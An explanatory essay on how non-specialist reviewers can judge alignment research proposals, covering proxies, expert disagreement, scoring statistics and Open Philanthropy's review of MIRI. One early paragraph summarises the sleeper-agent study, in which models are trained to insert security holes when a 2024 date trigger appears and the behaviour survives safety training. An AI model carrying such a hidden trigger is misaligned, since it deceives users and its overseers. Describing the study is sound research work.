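# How non-specialist reviewers can judge technical alignment research proposals

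## What a reviewer can judge without being able to check the research

Technical alignment research is theoretical or experimental work, as distinct from policy work, on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Charitable foundations, some governments and AI companies fund it, often by choosing among written proposals. Many reviewers are non-specialists who could not check a proposal's technical claims unaided. They rely on proxies, meaning things they can observe that stand in for research quality.

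An example of theoretical research comes from the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit. A trained neural network may behave well in every test and still do something disastrous on one input in a billion, which is too rare for any practical amount of testing to find. The center's researchers look for mathematical ways to estimate the probability of such an output from the network's weights, without having to observe one. A proposal to extend that work consists largely of definitions, conjectures and partial proofs. A reader who doesn't know the mathematics can understand why the estimate would be useful, but little else in the proposal.

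In a 2024 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through the usual kinds of safety training, and the hidden behaviour survived. A reviewer can easily picture this experiment, but still has to trust that the safety training was a fair version of what companies do, and that a flaw planted on purpose is informative about flaws that arise by accident.

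Even specialists often can't check the research in a proposal. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the technical AI safety research the foundation wanted to fund, described 21 research areas. Someone who has spent years on one may be close to a beginner in another.

### Who pays for the work and who judges it

The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its money from Coefficient. Smaller funders include EA Funds, which is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund. Some AI companies also support outside researchers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant for safety research on models with downloadable weights.

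Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make these decisions, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back for a year or two, partly because the foundation struggled to hire technical ones. He also reported that when the team looked for grants it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

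The money will probably grow faster than this small group can. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, May 2026) adds up three pools of AI wealth: about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, about $90 billion that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away, and about $60 billion from Anthropic's employees, whose donations the company matches. If the donors spend a tenth of that $370 billion each year, they will spend $37 billion a year. If valuations double and the donors spend 15%, the annual total will be roughly $100 billion.

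The spending rate is the weak point of the calculation. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away about 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, the same $370 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year. The contributor thought the estimate could also turn out far too low.

Events since then have made the high figures more plausible but not certain. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger,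 expected about $40 billion a year of new giving if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. A crash would undo much of this. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything.

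None of these totals is a forecast for alignment research. Anthropic also plans a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares, but *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that the company means to keep much of its safety research in-house and use the fund for other giving. The most relevant figure is Hazell's guess that AI safety grantmakers will soon direct more than $1 billion a year, and potentially several billion, though Hazell was arguing that the field needs more grantmakers. Even a smaller increase would mean many more decisions by people who are new to the subject.

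One survey suggests that funders often seek expert help in assessing AI proposals. Project Evident, an American nonprofit, interviewed 34 US funders that had made at least one grant to help a charity build or buy an AI tool. Future of Good's *Funders are receiving more AI proposals* (2025) reported that 68% sought help from outside experts in assessing such proposals, and 59% relied on expertise within their own organisation. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative could call on its own engineers and data scientists, while the Siegel Family Endowment looked for knowledgeable people willing to talk for an hour, paid or not. Some 88% of the sample came from the largest tenth of foundations, so smaller donors presumably have less help to call on. These proposals are also easier to judge than alignment research, because whether a charity's chatbot will work is a far more ordinary question than whether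 a new way of estimating rare failures will.

### Three questions and four proxies

A reviewer has to decide whether the problem matters, whether the method will work, and whether the team can carry it out. Suppose a team wants to repeat the planted-flaw experiment on a newer model. The problem matters if dangerous habits could plausibly survive training unnoticed, and a careful generalist can partly judge that by reading the arguments on each side. Whether the method will work depends on how the team plants the flaw and which safety training it applies, and a generalist can judge very little of that. The team's ability depends partly on ordinary facts, such as whether its members have trained models of this size before and whether they finished their last project.

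A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Excellent researchers with a sound method achieve little if the problem they work on doesn't matter. Yet funders often combine their judgments into one score. *Our grantmaking process* describes how one AI risk fund does this. A lead assessor scores each application from −5 to +5, then other fund managers read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. A middling average could reflect doubts about the problem or about the team, and the applicant would need different advice in each case.

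The proxies bear on the three questions unequally:

- A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from the proposed work to lower risk from AI. It mostly addresses whether the problem matters. An outsider can check it for gaps, but a fluent writer can produce a good one for a method that will fail.
- A track record is what the applicants have already produced and how it was received. It is mainly evidence about the people.
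- An endorsement is a favourable judgement from an adviser, mentor, referee or other person who knows the field. It can address any of the three questions, so a reviewer needs to find out which one the endorser had in mind.
- Early results are pilot findings or first papers offered as evidence that a line of work will succeed. They come closest to testing the method, and they are also the hardest of the four for an outsider to read.

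Applicants know that funders look at these things. According to Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors can pool their grantmaking, there are "very few reliable proxies" for the quality of a grant, and even fewer that are hard to game.

### Goldman's novice and the experts

Plato asked whether a layman could tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up a modern version, in which a novice hears two experts disagree and has to decide which to believe without first becoming an expert. The novice shouldn't try to settle the technical question personally, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper that criticizes the whole project, agrees with Goldman on that. The novice therefore has to judge the experts instead.

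Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that non-specialists can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including formal credentials), signs of their interests or biases, and their track records.

Track record appears on both lists. A theory of change is an argument, and early results are partly evidence within an argument and partly the start of a track record. Endorsement covers two of Goldman's kinds of evidence, which are worth distinguishing. A referee who thinks the method will work is agreeing with the applicant, while a mentor who calls the applicant the best student in years is appraising a person and may have no opinion about the method.

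The four proxies leave out interests and biases, which Goldman points out are often among the easier things for an outsider to find out. They can also matter a lot. In a 1999 comparison of published cancer drug studies that Goldman cites, 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A grant reviewer can at least ask whether an endorser has worked with the applicant, shares an employer or funder with them, or would gain if the line of research became fashionable.

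Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, whose truth a novice cannot check, and exoteric ones, whose truth a novice can check. The important premises in a technical argument are mostly esoteric, so the argument itself gives a novice limited help. But if one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other never manages a reply, the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that an expert can give the same impression by being quick and polished. A grant proposal usually lacks even this indirect evidence, because nobody in it argues the other side. A funder can partly fix that by sending a critic's objections to the applicant and reading the reply.

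Goldman's most useful point for grant review is that a second favourable expert adds evidence only in some cases. Suppose a reviewer thinks a proposal has a 20% chance of being good, and consults a referee who endorses 60% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. An endorsement is twice as likely if the proposal is good, so it doubles the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, and the probability rises to 33%. If a second referee with the same endorsement rates examines the work separately and also endorses it, the odds double again and the probability rises to 50%. The second endorsement adds this much only if the referee examined the work separately.

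Now suppose the second referee goes along with the first 80% of the time, whether the proposal is good or bad. The second endorsement then multiplies the odds by one, so the probability stays at 33%. A tenth endorsement of this kind would not change it either. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. According to Goldman, this can happen if the second expert has evidence of their own, or has looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons and found none.

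At the AI risk fund, the other managers read the lead assessor's write-up before they score, so their scores can easily lose their independence. Some of them surely read it critically, which is Goldman's second way. But when four scores agree, the fund can't tell from the scores how many separate judgements it has. Asking each manager for a private score before they read the write-up would take almost no extra effort.

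Alignment is a small field with few funders, so the worry extends beyond any one committee. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complained that organisations presenting themselves as independent evaluators of AI share board members, advisers and funders. One example was a board member and former chief operating officer of the evaluator METR who had earlier been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Shared personnel are a reason to ask how each endorser formed their opinion instead of only counting endorsements, though they do not show that anyone copied anyone else's.

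A donor can also hand the decision to someone else. Lightcone Commons lets donors follow the recommendations of evaluators, who earn 2% of the money that donors allot to them, and it keeps records so that donors can review an evaluator's past recommendations. This is sensible for a busy donor, but it raises Goldman's problem again, because the donor still has to decide which evaluator to trust.

### How much a noisy judgement is worth

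The quality of a set of judgements depends on its reliability and its predictive validity. Reliability is how consistently different reviewers, or the same process run twice, reach the same verdict on a proposal. Predictive validity is how strongly judgements made before the work correlate with how the work turns out. Reviewers who all favoured applicants from famous universities would be highly reliable, but their judgements might have no predictive validity.

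Averaging several reviewers raises reliability by an amount that the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown worked out in 1910. If a single reviewer's reliability is ρ, the average of k reviewers has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Suppose the correlation between reviewers' scores is ρ = 0.2, which is not unusually low for grant reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average score of three reviewers then has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43. Reaching 0.8 takes sixteen reviewers (3.2 / 4 = 0.8), and few funders could find that many qualified people for one alignment proposal. The formula also doesn't distinguish shared insight from shared prejudice, since both make reviewers agree.

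The reliability of a reviewer's scores limits how well they can predict outcomes. The correlation between scores and outcomes, called validity, cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability, so a single reviewer with a reliability of 0.2 can have a validity of at most about 0.45.

A second formula turns validity into results. When a funder ranks proposals and takes the best-scoring ones,

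average gain = validity × selection intensity,

where the gain is how far the funded projects exceed the average proposal, in standard deviations of quality. Selection intensity is how far the funded proposals' scores exceed the average score, also in standard deviations. For the top 10% of a normal distribution it is about 1.75. A reviewer with validity 0.2 therefore gains about 0.35 standard deviations, which puts the typical funded project near the 64th percentile of everything submitted. At validity 0.5 the gain is 0.88, near the 81st percentile.

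Together, the two formulas show how much extra reviewers help. If each reviewer has a reliability of 0.2 and a validity of 0.2, averaging three of them raises validity to about 0.29 and the gain to 0.51, while averaging sixteen raises them to 0.40 and 0.70. The first two extra reviewers therefore bring almost half the improvement that fifteen would. A larger budget reduces the gain from reviewers' judgement unless the number of good proposals grows with it. A funder that can afford half of all proposals instead of a tenth has a selection intensity of only 0.8, so at a validity of 0.2 the gain shrinks to 0.16.

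All this assumes that quality follows a normal distribution, so the best project is at most a few standard deviations better than the average one. Funders of early-stage alignment work generally disagree. EA Funds expects most grants from its new fund to achieve little or nothing, with "the occasional home run" making up for the rest.

If that is right, the average gain is a poor guide, and what matters is whether the few exceptional projects get funded. If a funder can support 10 of 100 proposals, a lottery would include the single best one 10% of the time, a reviewer with validity 0.2 about 21% of the time, and a reviewer with validity 0.5 about 49% of the time. Or suppose value follows a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal), skewed enough that the best tenth of proposals account for about three-quarters of the total value. If validity is now measured against the logarithm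 of value, the tenth chosen by a reviewer with validity 0.2 captures around 19% of the total, and the tenth chosen by a reviewer with validity 0.5 captures about 39%.

Better judgement is therefore worth more when hits are rare, though a weak reviewer still misses most of what matters. Luck also has more influence. A funder with thirty grants may have no hits despite good judgement, or one hit despite poor judgement, and will have trouble telling whether judgement or luck explains the result. Extreme outcomes can also be harmful. *Our grantmaking process* names work that speeds up AI progress as an example of something a grant could fund that would do active harm.

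### Why alignment gives funders so little feedback

Validity is a correlation with outcomes, so estimating it requires outcomes. Goldman thought track record might be the novice's best evidence for this reason. Novices can't evaluate an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but on the day anyone in the right town can look up and see whether it was right. An expert who is repeatedly right in this way earns the trust of people who never understand the method. That expert can then vouch for others, which extends trust to experts whose predictions novices haven't checked.

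Alignment research makes few predictions that outsiders can check as easily as the date of an eclipse. The outcome that matters most is whether future AI systems, more capable than today's, do what people intend. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* gave two motivations for its 2025 call: finding safety techniques for language-model agents near the human level, and finding techniques that could scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Researchers can try the first kind on existing systems and get results within months. The decisive test of the second kind has not happened, and if a technique fails that test, it may be too late for the funder to use the result.

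Researchers also disagree about what has counted as progress so far. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) thanked people who had pursued ambitious safety research that did not pan out, and argued that jobs and funding favour less risky choices. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, replied that it depended on the research. Given what people knew at the outset, Shlegeris was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its theoretical programme. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks work by examining their internals, was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because its researchers could have been doing something more useful. Interpretability has produced a great many papers, so a funder who scored its grants by counting papers would have reached the opposite conclusion from Shlegeris.

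Anyone can verify some parts of an alignment researcher's track record, such as whether the team finished the project, whether the code ran, and whether other groups used the tool. The rest mostly shows how other researchers received the work, so it is closer to a collection of earlier endorsements than to a list of correct predictions. A reviewer who counts both an applicant's reputation and a letter from someone who helped build it may be counting one opinion twice.

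## Open Philanthropy's review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016–2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI had been worried about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone, but few academics had read its mathematical work. Open Philanthropy found the work "especially difficult to evaluate", so it recruited qualified reviewers. It later published its reasoning and many of the reviews, and MIRI published the forecasts its director had made before seeing the reviews.

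### What MIRI was working on

MIRI called its main programme Agent Foundations. It used mathematics to study how an idealised system that pursues goals should form beliefs and make decisions, and where existing theory gives no answer or a bad one. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) described the method. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, and his colleagues imagined designing a safe AI system, on a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, and looked for obstacles that nobody knew how to overcome even in principle.

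One of these obstacles is logical uncertainty, the uncertainty of someone who has all the facts but hasn't done the calculation. Ordinary probability theory deals badly with this, though it works well when facts are missing, as when someone who hasn't seen how a die landed gives each face a probability of 1/6. The theory requires anything that follows logically from what you know to get probability 1, so a reasoner who obeyed it would already know every theorem. For example, the definition of pi settles what its 10^100th digit is, so the reasoner must give the claim "that digit is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, even though nobody can compute the digit and the sensible answer is about 1/10.

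MIRI looked for weaker rules that a real computation could satisfy. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relations between claims. If two claims exclude each other, for instance, their probabilities add up to at most 1 even before anyone knows which is true. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave a method that learns from patterns. After seeing many digits of pi, it would assign the same probability to a distant digit being 5 as to it being 3. Soares didn't find either paper compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the finding that the simplest ways of getting the two properties were incompatible.

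Systems that reason about themselves pose a further obstacle. A program might install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will check its own successors in the same way, so the old one has to rely on proofs made by methods like its own. Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, which seems to rule this out. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* avoided the problem by using an existing proof-checking language, HOL, to build a series of systems, each of which assumes slightly more than the one before it about how large infinite sets can be. If a system in the series can prove a statement using n of these assumptions, the statement is true provided that n + 1 of them hold. A program could then approve a chain of successors of any chosen finite length.

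MIRI's theory of change, as Soares put it, was that people would need a principled understanding of how an AI system reasons before they could trust one smarter than themselves, and that logic was the simplest setting in which to start. MIRI did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of theorem provers. Most of the later disagreement was about the many steps between a tower of proof checkers and a safe AI system.

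### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy the three papers above, an unfinished draft called *Optimal Predictors*, and an unpublished result on logical uncertainty, all from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what one more hire would contribute. This also avoided older work on which Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy adviser, might have collaborated.

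The five papers differed slightly from MIRI's own top five. Soares had counted the two logical uncertainty papers as a single result and also listed a paper on a problem in game theory. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of getting a "good" from an external reviewer, well above the chance he gave any of the papers that Open Philanthropy sent out.

The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, and Olah and Amodei were among the founders of Anthropic. Two of the advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, at most two per paper. It could find only one suitable outside reviewer for the HOL paper. MIRI presented the unpublished result in person to Christiano and to Daniel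 Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours, including many conversations with MIRI's staff, trying to understand the agenda and why it might matter. After the reviews were in, Dewey, Nick Beckstead (who led the investigation) and Holden Karnofsky (the executive director) met the advisers for a full day.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether solving the problems MIRI was working on would reduce the risk from AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on them. It asked the outside academics only about the progress. In an email that Soares reproduced, Beckstead said the academics would judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding reasoning, but not for reducing AI risk. The advisers would judge how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda on its own terms and, separately, the extent to which further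 work of this kind would help with AI risk.

This was a good way to divide the work, because a logician can tell whether a theorem is new without having any view about AI. The same logician's opinion on AI risk would have been a layman's, but readers might have given it the weight of a professor's. However, the division left the question of relevance to a small group of advisers who had views of their own. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out research problems for machine learning, and MIRI (2016) pointed out that Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund related work. The advisers may well have written that paper because they had thought hard about what would be useful, but they were still judging an alternative to their own approach.

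The four opinions were also not entirely independent, because one adviser added a passage to a review after talking to other reviewers. By Goldman's reasoning about experts who influence each other, they were somewhat weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been.

### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy reported that both groups found the progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. According to its summary, the advisers thought the work as a whole was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that the student would have done substantially more with supervision. The HOL paper was a notable exception, and *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews.

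The individual reviews are more uneven than this summary. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five from outside academics and four from advisers. Open Philanthropy asked the academics how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The reviewer of the HOL paper guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert such as a postdoc would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the argument up correctly. Their estimates differed by a factor of roughly ten, although both reviewers were qualified and the question was concrete. Neither reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* gave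 an estimate.

Difficulty is also a doubtful measure of value. Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had warned that techniques usable in a safe AI system would probably have very simple cores, which a reviewer would look at and think "Oh I could have thought of that." This is a fair point about value, but a funder can still use difficulty to judge the team, because if many people could do the work in a week, there is less reason to pay this group for it.

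On relevance, the advisers generally did not think solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to reach. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

The HOL paper shows that a reviewer can judge the quality and relevance of the same work very differently. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only occasionally. The other adviser rated it about as promising as most safety research proposals. Both said they weren't well qualified to judge its technical merit. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that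 they had misunderstood or misjudged the result. Open Philanthropy's advisers were among the best-placed people in the world to review this work, but they were close to being non-specialists on parts of it. After Dewey's 100 hours, Open Philanthropy's staff were still not confident that they fully understood the research.

Christiano had thought about these topics the longest of the four and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might reflect deeper understanding, and counted it as a reason to doubt its own low opinion. He might equally have stayed with the topics because he found them promising, as people tend to do. Christiano had also written a paper with two MIRI researchers the year before.

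A funder can test these explanations by asking the optimist for an argument that the others haven't considered and seeing whether it changes their minds. Counting years of experience won't show which explanation is right. Something like this test happened on a small scale with the adviser who added to a review. After talking to the other reviewers, the adviser described a connection, which they had not appreciated at first, between logical uncertainty and how AI systems cope with unfamiliar conditions. The adviser still found part of the argument unsatisfying, and their overall rating stayed low.

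### A lukewarm review, predicted in advance

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to forecast them. Soares gave probabilities that an external reviewer would think each paper bad, "meh" or good:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both saw little significance in it |
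| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers; reviews unpublished |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The only reviewer was impressed |

MIRI said afterwards that the reviews were mostly in line with these predictions, while noting that Soares had made them with low confidence. The numbers support this only partly. Count the five published external reviews as two mehs for *Inductive Coherence*, two bads for *Asymptotic Convergence* and a good for the HOL paper. If each verdict was a separate draw, Soares's forecasts gave that combination a probability of 0.6² × 0.35² × 0.1, or about 0.0044. Someone who knew nothing and gave every verdict one chance in three would have given it about 0.0041. Soares did clearly better than that on the two disappointing papers and lost nearly all of the advantage on the one that went well. (If both bads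 were really mehs, Soares comes out ahead by a factor of almost three.)

Soares's forecasts in words were better. He rightly expected reviewers to find *Inductive Coherence* correct and fairly well written but to wonder what problem it solved, and to complain that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard tools. He also said he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found several gaps in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* and concluded that the result could not be established as written. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, then posted clarifications.

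MIRI also told Open Philanthropy, more broadly, that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer conversations than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was true, a lukewarm review was very weak evidence. For example, a funder might start out 30% confident that a line of research is valuable. If valuable work gets a lukewarm or bad review 80% of the time, the rate Soares expected for *Inductive Coherence*, and worthless work gets one 95% of the time, one such review should lower the funder's confidence only to about 27%.

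The forecast's accuracy doesn't support MIRI's case either, because a sceptic who thought the papers were mediocre would have predicted the same reviews. Applicants with weak work also have good reason to warn that experts won't appreciate it. An accurate forecast supports an applicant's case only if a sceptic would have predicted something different.

MIRI said that the value of the two logical uncertainty papers lay in how they fitted together, and that combining them had led to a stronger, unpublished result. But Open Philanthropy had sent them out as separate papers, so the external reviewers had little chance to assess that claim.

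Soares also tried to identify where the two sides disagreed. Both thought that people would probably build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reasoned. Soares was more pessimistic about making such systems safe, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. A referee cannot settle either point by checking a mathematical proof.

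### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought one could make a case for any annual amount from nothing to $1.5 million, and settled on $500,000 for one year, when MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year. It chose the grant's size partly to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all its funding needs.

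Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money were not about its papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right goals since at least 2001, when very few people paid attention to the problem, and it had helped other researchers and organisations get started. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to bring more people into a small field, and thought its unusual pessimism about standard approaches added variety. MIRI was also ready to spend the money, and Open Philanthropy thought its senior staff deserved some compensation for the great deal of time they had given the review. Open Philanthropy's non-technical reservations were that MIRI's way of communicating had, in its view, often put mainstream AI researchers off the subject, and that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning.

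A non-specialist can check many of these points, which form a track record of the organisation's influence rather than of the quality of its theorems. Open Philanthropy also counted the two organisations' shared values in MIRI's favour, particularly those of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Shared values are relevant to whether MIRI would spend the money as intended, but they can also lead a funder to favour its friends.

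The technical review was the main reason Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant. But uncertainty about the review counted in favour of supporting MIRI. Open Philanthropy reasoned that few people were qualified to assess MIRI, so its own low estimate might be wrong, in which case supporting the work could be very valuable. I would be wary of that argument on its own, because it favours any sufficiently obscure project.

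Open Philanthropy set a deadline to limit the risk. It was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

The unpublished result became a paper, *Logical Induction*, in September 2016. *Logical Induction* describes a market in which traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements, and treats the prices as probabilities. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Many desirable properties follow from that condition, including versions of the two that had been hard to combine, but the paper's algorithm for producing such prices is far too slow to use.

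In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's logical induction work. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and by the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparably qualified person who was as excited. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted Open Philanthropy's account of the review as a sign that the funder now thought better of MIRI's technical output.

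There is a good case for taking the review seriously. It concerned a new and stronger result, which MIRI had said in 2016 was more impressive than its older work. Open Philanthropy also drew a modest conclusion from the review: it remained sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but now had a more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

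A funder looking for rare successes can reasonably give a lot of weight to one well-qualified enthusiast. If four expert advisers each think a project has a 2% chance of great success and a fifth thinks it has a 20% chance, the average estimate rises from 2% to 5.6%, even though most of the advisers remain sceptical.

The case against is that Open Philanthropy had been looking for such a person, and a funder who looks long enough will usually find one. If, for example, an outstanding researcher would praise work this highly 30% of the time when it was valuable and 5% of the time when it wasn't, praise from the only person asked would multiply the odds that the work is valuable by six. At the same rates, if a funder asks ten people separately and reports only that at least one was very positive, the multiplier falls to about 2.4, because at least one would be very positive 97% of the time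 with valuable work and 40% of the time with the rest. If exactly one of the ten was very positive, the multiplier is 6 × (0.70/0.95)⁹, or about 0.4, so the ten opinions together are evidence against the work.

In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy doesn't name the reviewer, give their reasons or say how many other people it had asked. The dozen reviewers from 2016 can't simply be counted as failed attempts to get an endorsement, since most of them had never seen logical induction. The endorsement was probably decent evidence that MIRI could produce high-quality technical work, which had been in doubt. It was weaker evidence that the work would reduce the risk from AI, which was what the advisers doubted most. A funder could make this kind of evidence much easier to interpret by writing down, before approaching anyone, how many people it will ask and what answer would change its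 mind.

The review was only one of the reasons for the decision. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that there was a strong chance it would renew its support the following year. By 2017 it had also made several more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI, a concern unrelated to the quality of MIRI's research.

### What became of the research

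Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI kept growing. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) announced $2.65 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy added $7.7 million in 2020. In both announcements, Open Philanthropy said that the basic pros and cons were much the same as before and that a committee's combined judgements had set the amount. MIRI (2020) calculated that it would receive $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. General support since 2016 came to about $14.6 million across four grants, the smallest of which came with the most detailed public assessment.

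In 2017 MIRI began new research directions that were separate from Agent Foundations and more focused on engineering. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on them, and a summary for the forum LessWrong, *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, quoted Soares's judgement that they had "largely failed". This does not confirm the 2016 review, which had assessed different work. Theoretical research in the older style continued, and the summary listed two examples of it as MIRI's most interesting publications of the year. In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

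The advisers' forecast about deep learning has held up well so far. Ten years into their 20-year window, deep learning has produced all the most capable general AI systems, and Agent Foundations has not become a visible part of how companies train or test them. Soares hoped that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. That has not happened, though MIRI was a very small group to attempt it.

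His other claim, that smarter-than-human AI will be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, remains open. MIRI could fairly reply that powerful systems nobody fully understands are exactly what it was worried about. The advisers seem to have been right that builders of deep learning systems would make little use of this research, but those builders may still need the understanding MIRI was looking for.

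## The Long-Term Future Fund's small grants, 2017–2026

Open Philanthropy's programme officer could spend 100 hours investigating MIRI because millions of dollars were at stake. The Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds ran with money from many donors, could rarely spend that long on an application. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants, totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $42,000, for work to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, increasingly those involving AI. At $100 an hour, a 100-hour investigation would have added $10,000 to the cost of each grant. Many applicants were individuals who had published little.

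Nick Beckstead, who led the MIRI investigation, also ran the fund at first and gave mostly to established organisations. In 2018 a new team under Oliver Habryka began making more speculative grants and explaining many of them in public.

### What the managers looked for

The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications much like the AI risk fund described earlier, averaging managers' scores between −5 and +5 and approving grants above a threshold. Each application's lead manager also corresponded with the applicant and checked references. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), managers mainly tried to decide whether an application fell above or below the threshold, and scored clear cases less precisely. This saved time, but the scores were less precise as a result, so the difference between a 3.5 and a 4.5 was never a careful prediction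 that anyone could later compare with results.

The fund's explanations of its spring 2019 grants give a better idea of the reasoning, though the manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote its explanation. One grant went to Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student. Turner had proposed limiting an AI agent's side effects by penalising it for changing its ability to achieve other goals, so an agent told to make paperclips might stop after a few thousand. The manager who recommended the grant thought such work was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment, and knew other researchers who agreed. But the manager admired Turner's approach to the research, and several researchers the manager trusted were excited about the work. Without their endorsement, the manager would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none.

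A manager who knew the field well formed an opinion of the method and then mostly deferred to other people. By Goldman's standard, this was reasonable if the enthusiasts had reasons of their own. The grant is also a poor test of the manager's technical judgement, because the decision to fund it went against that judgement.

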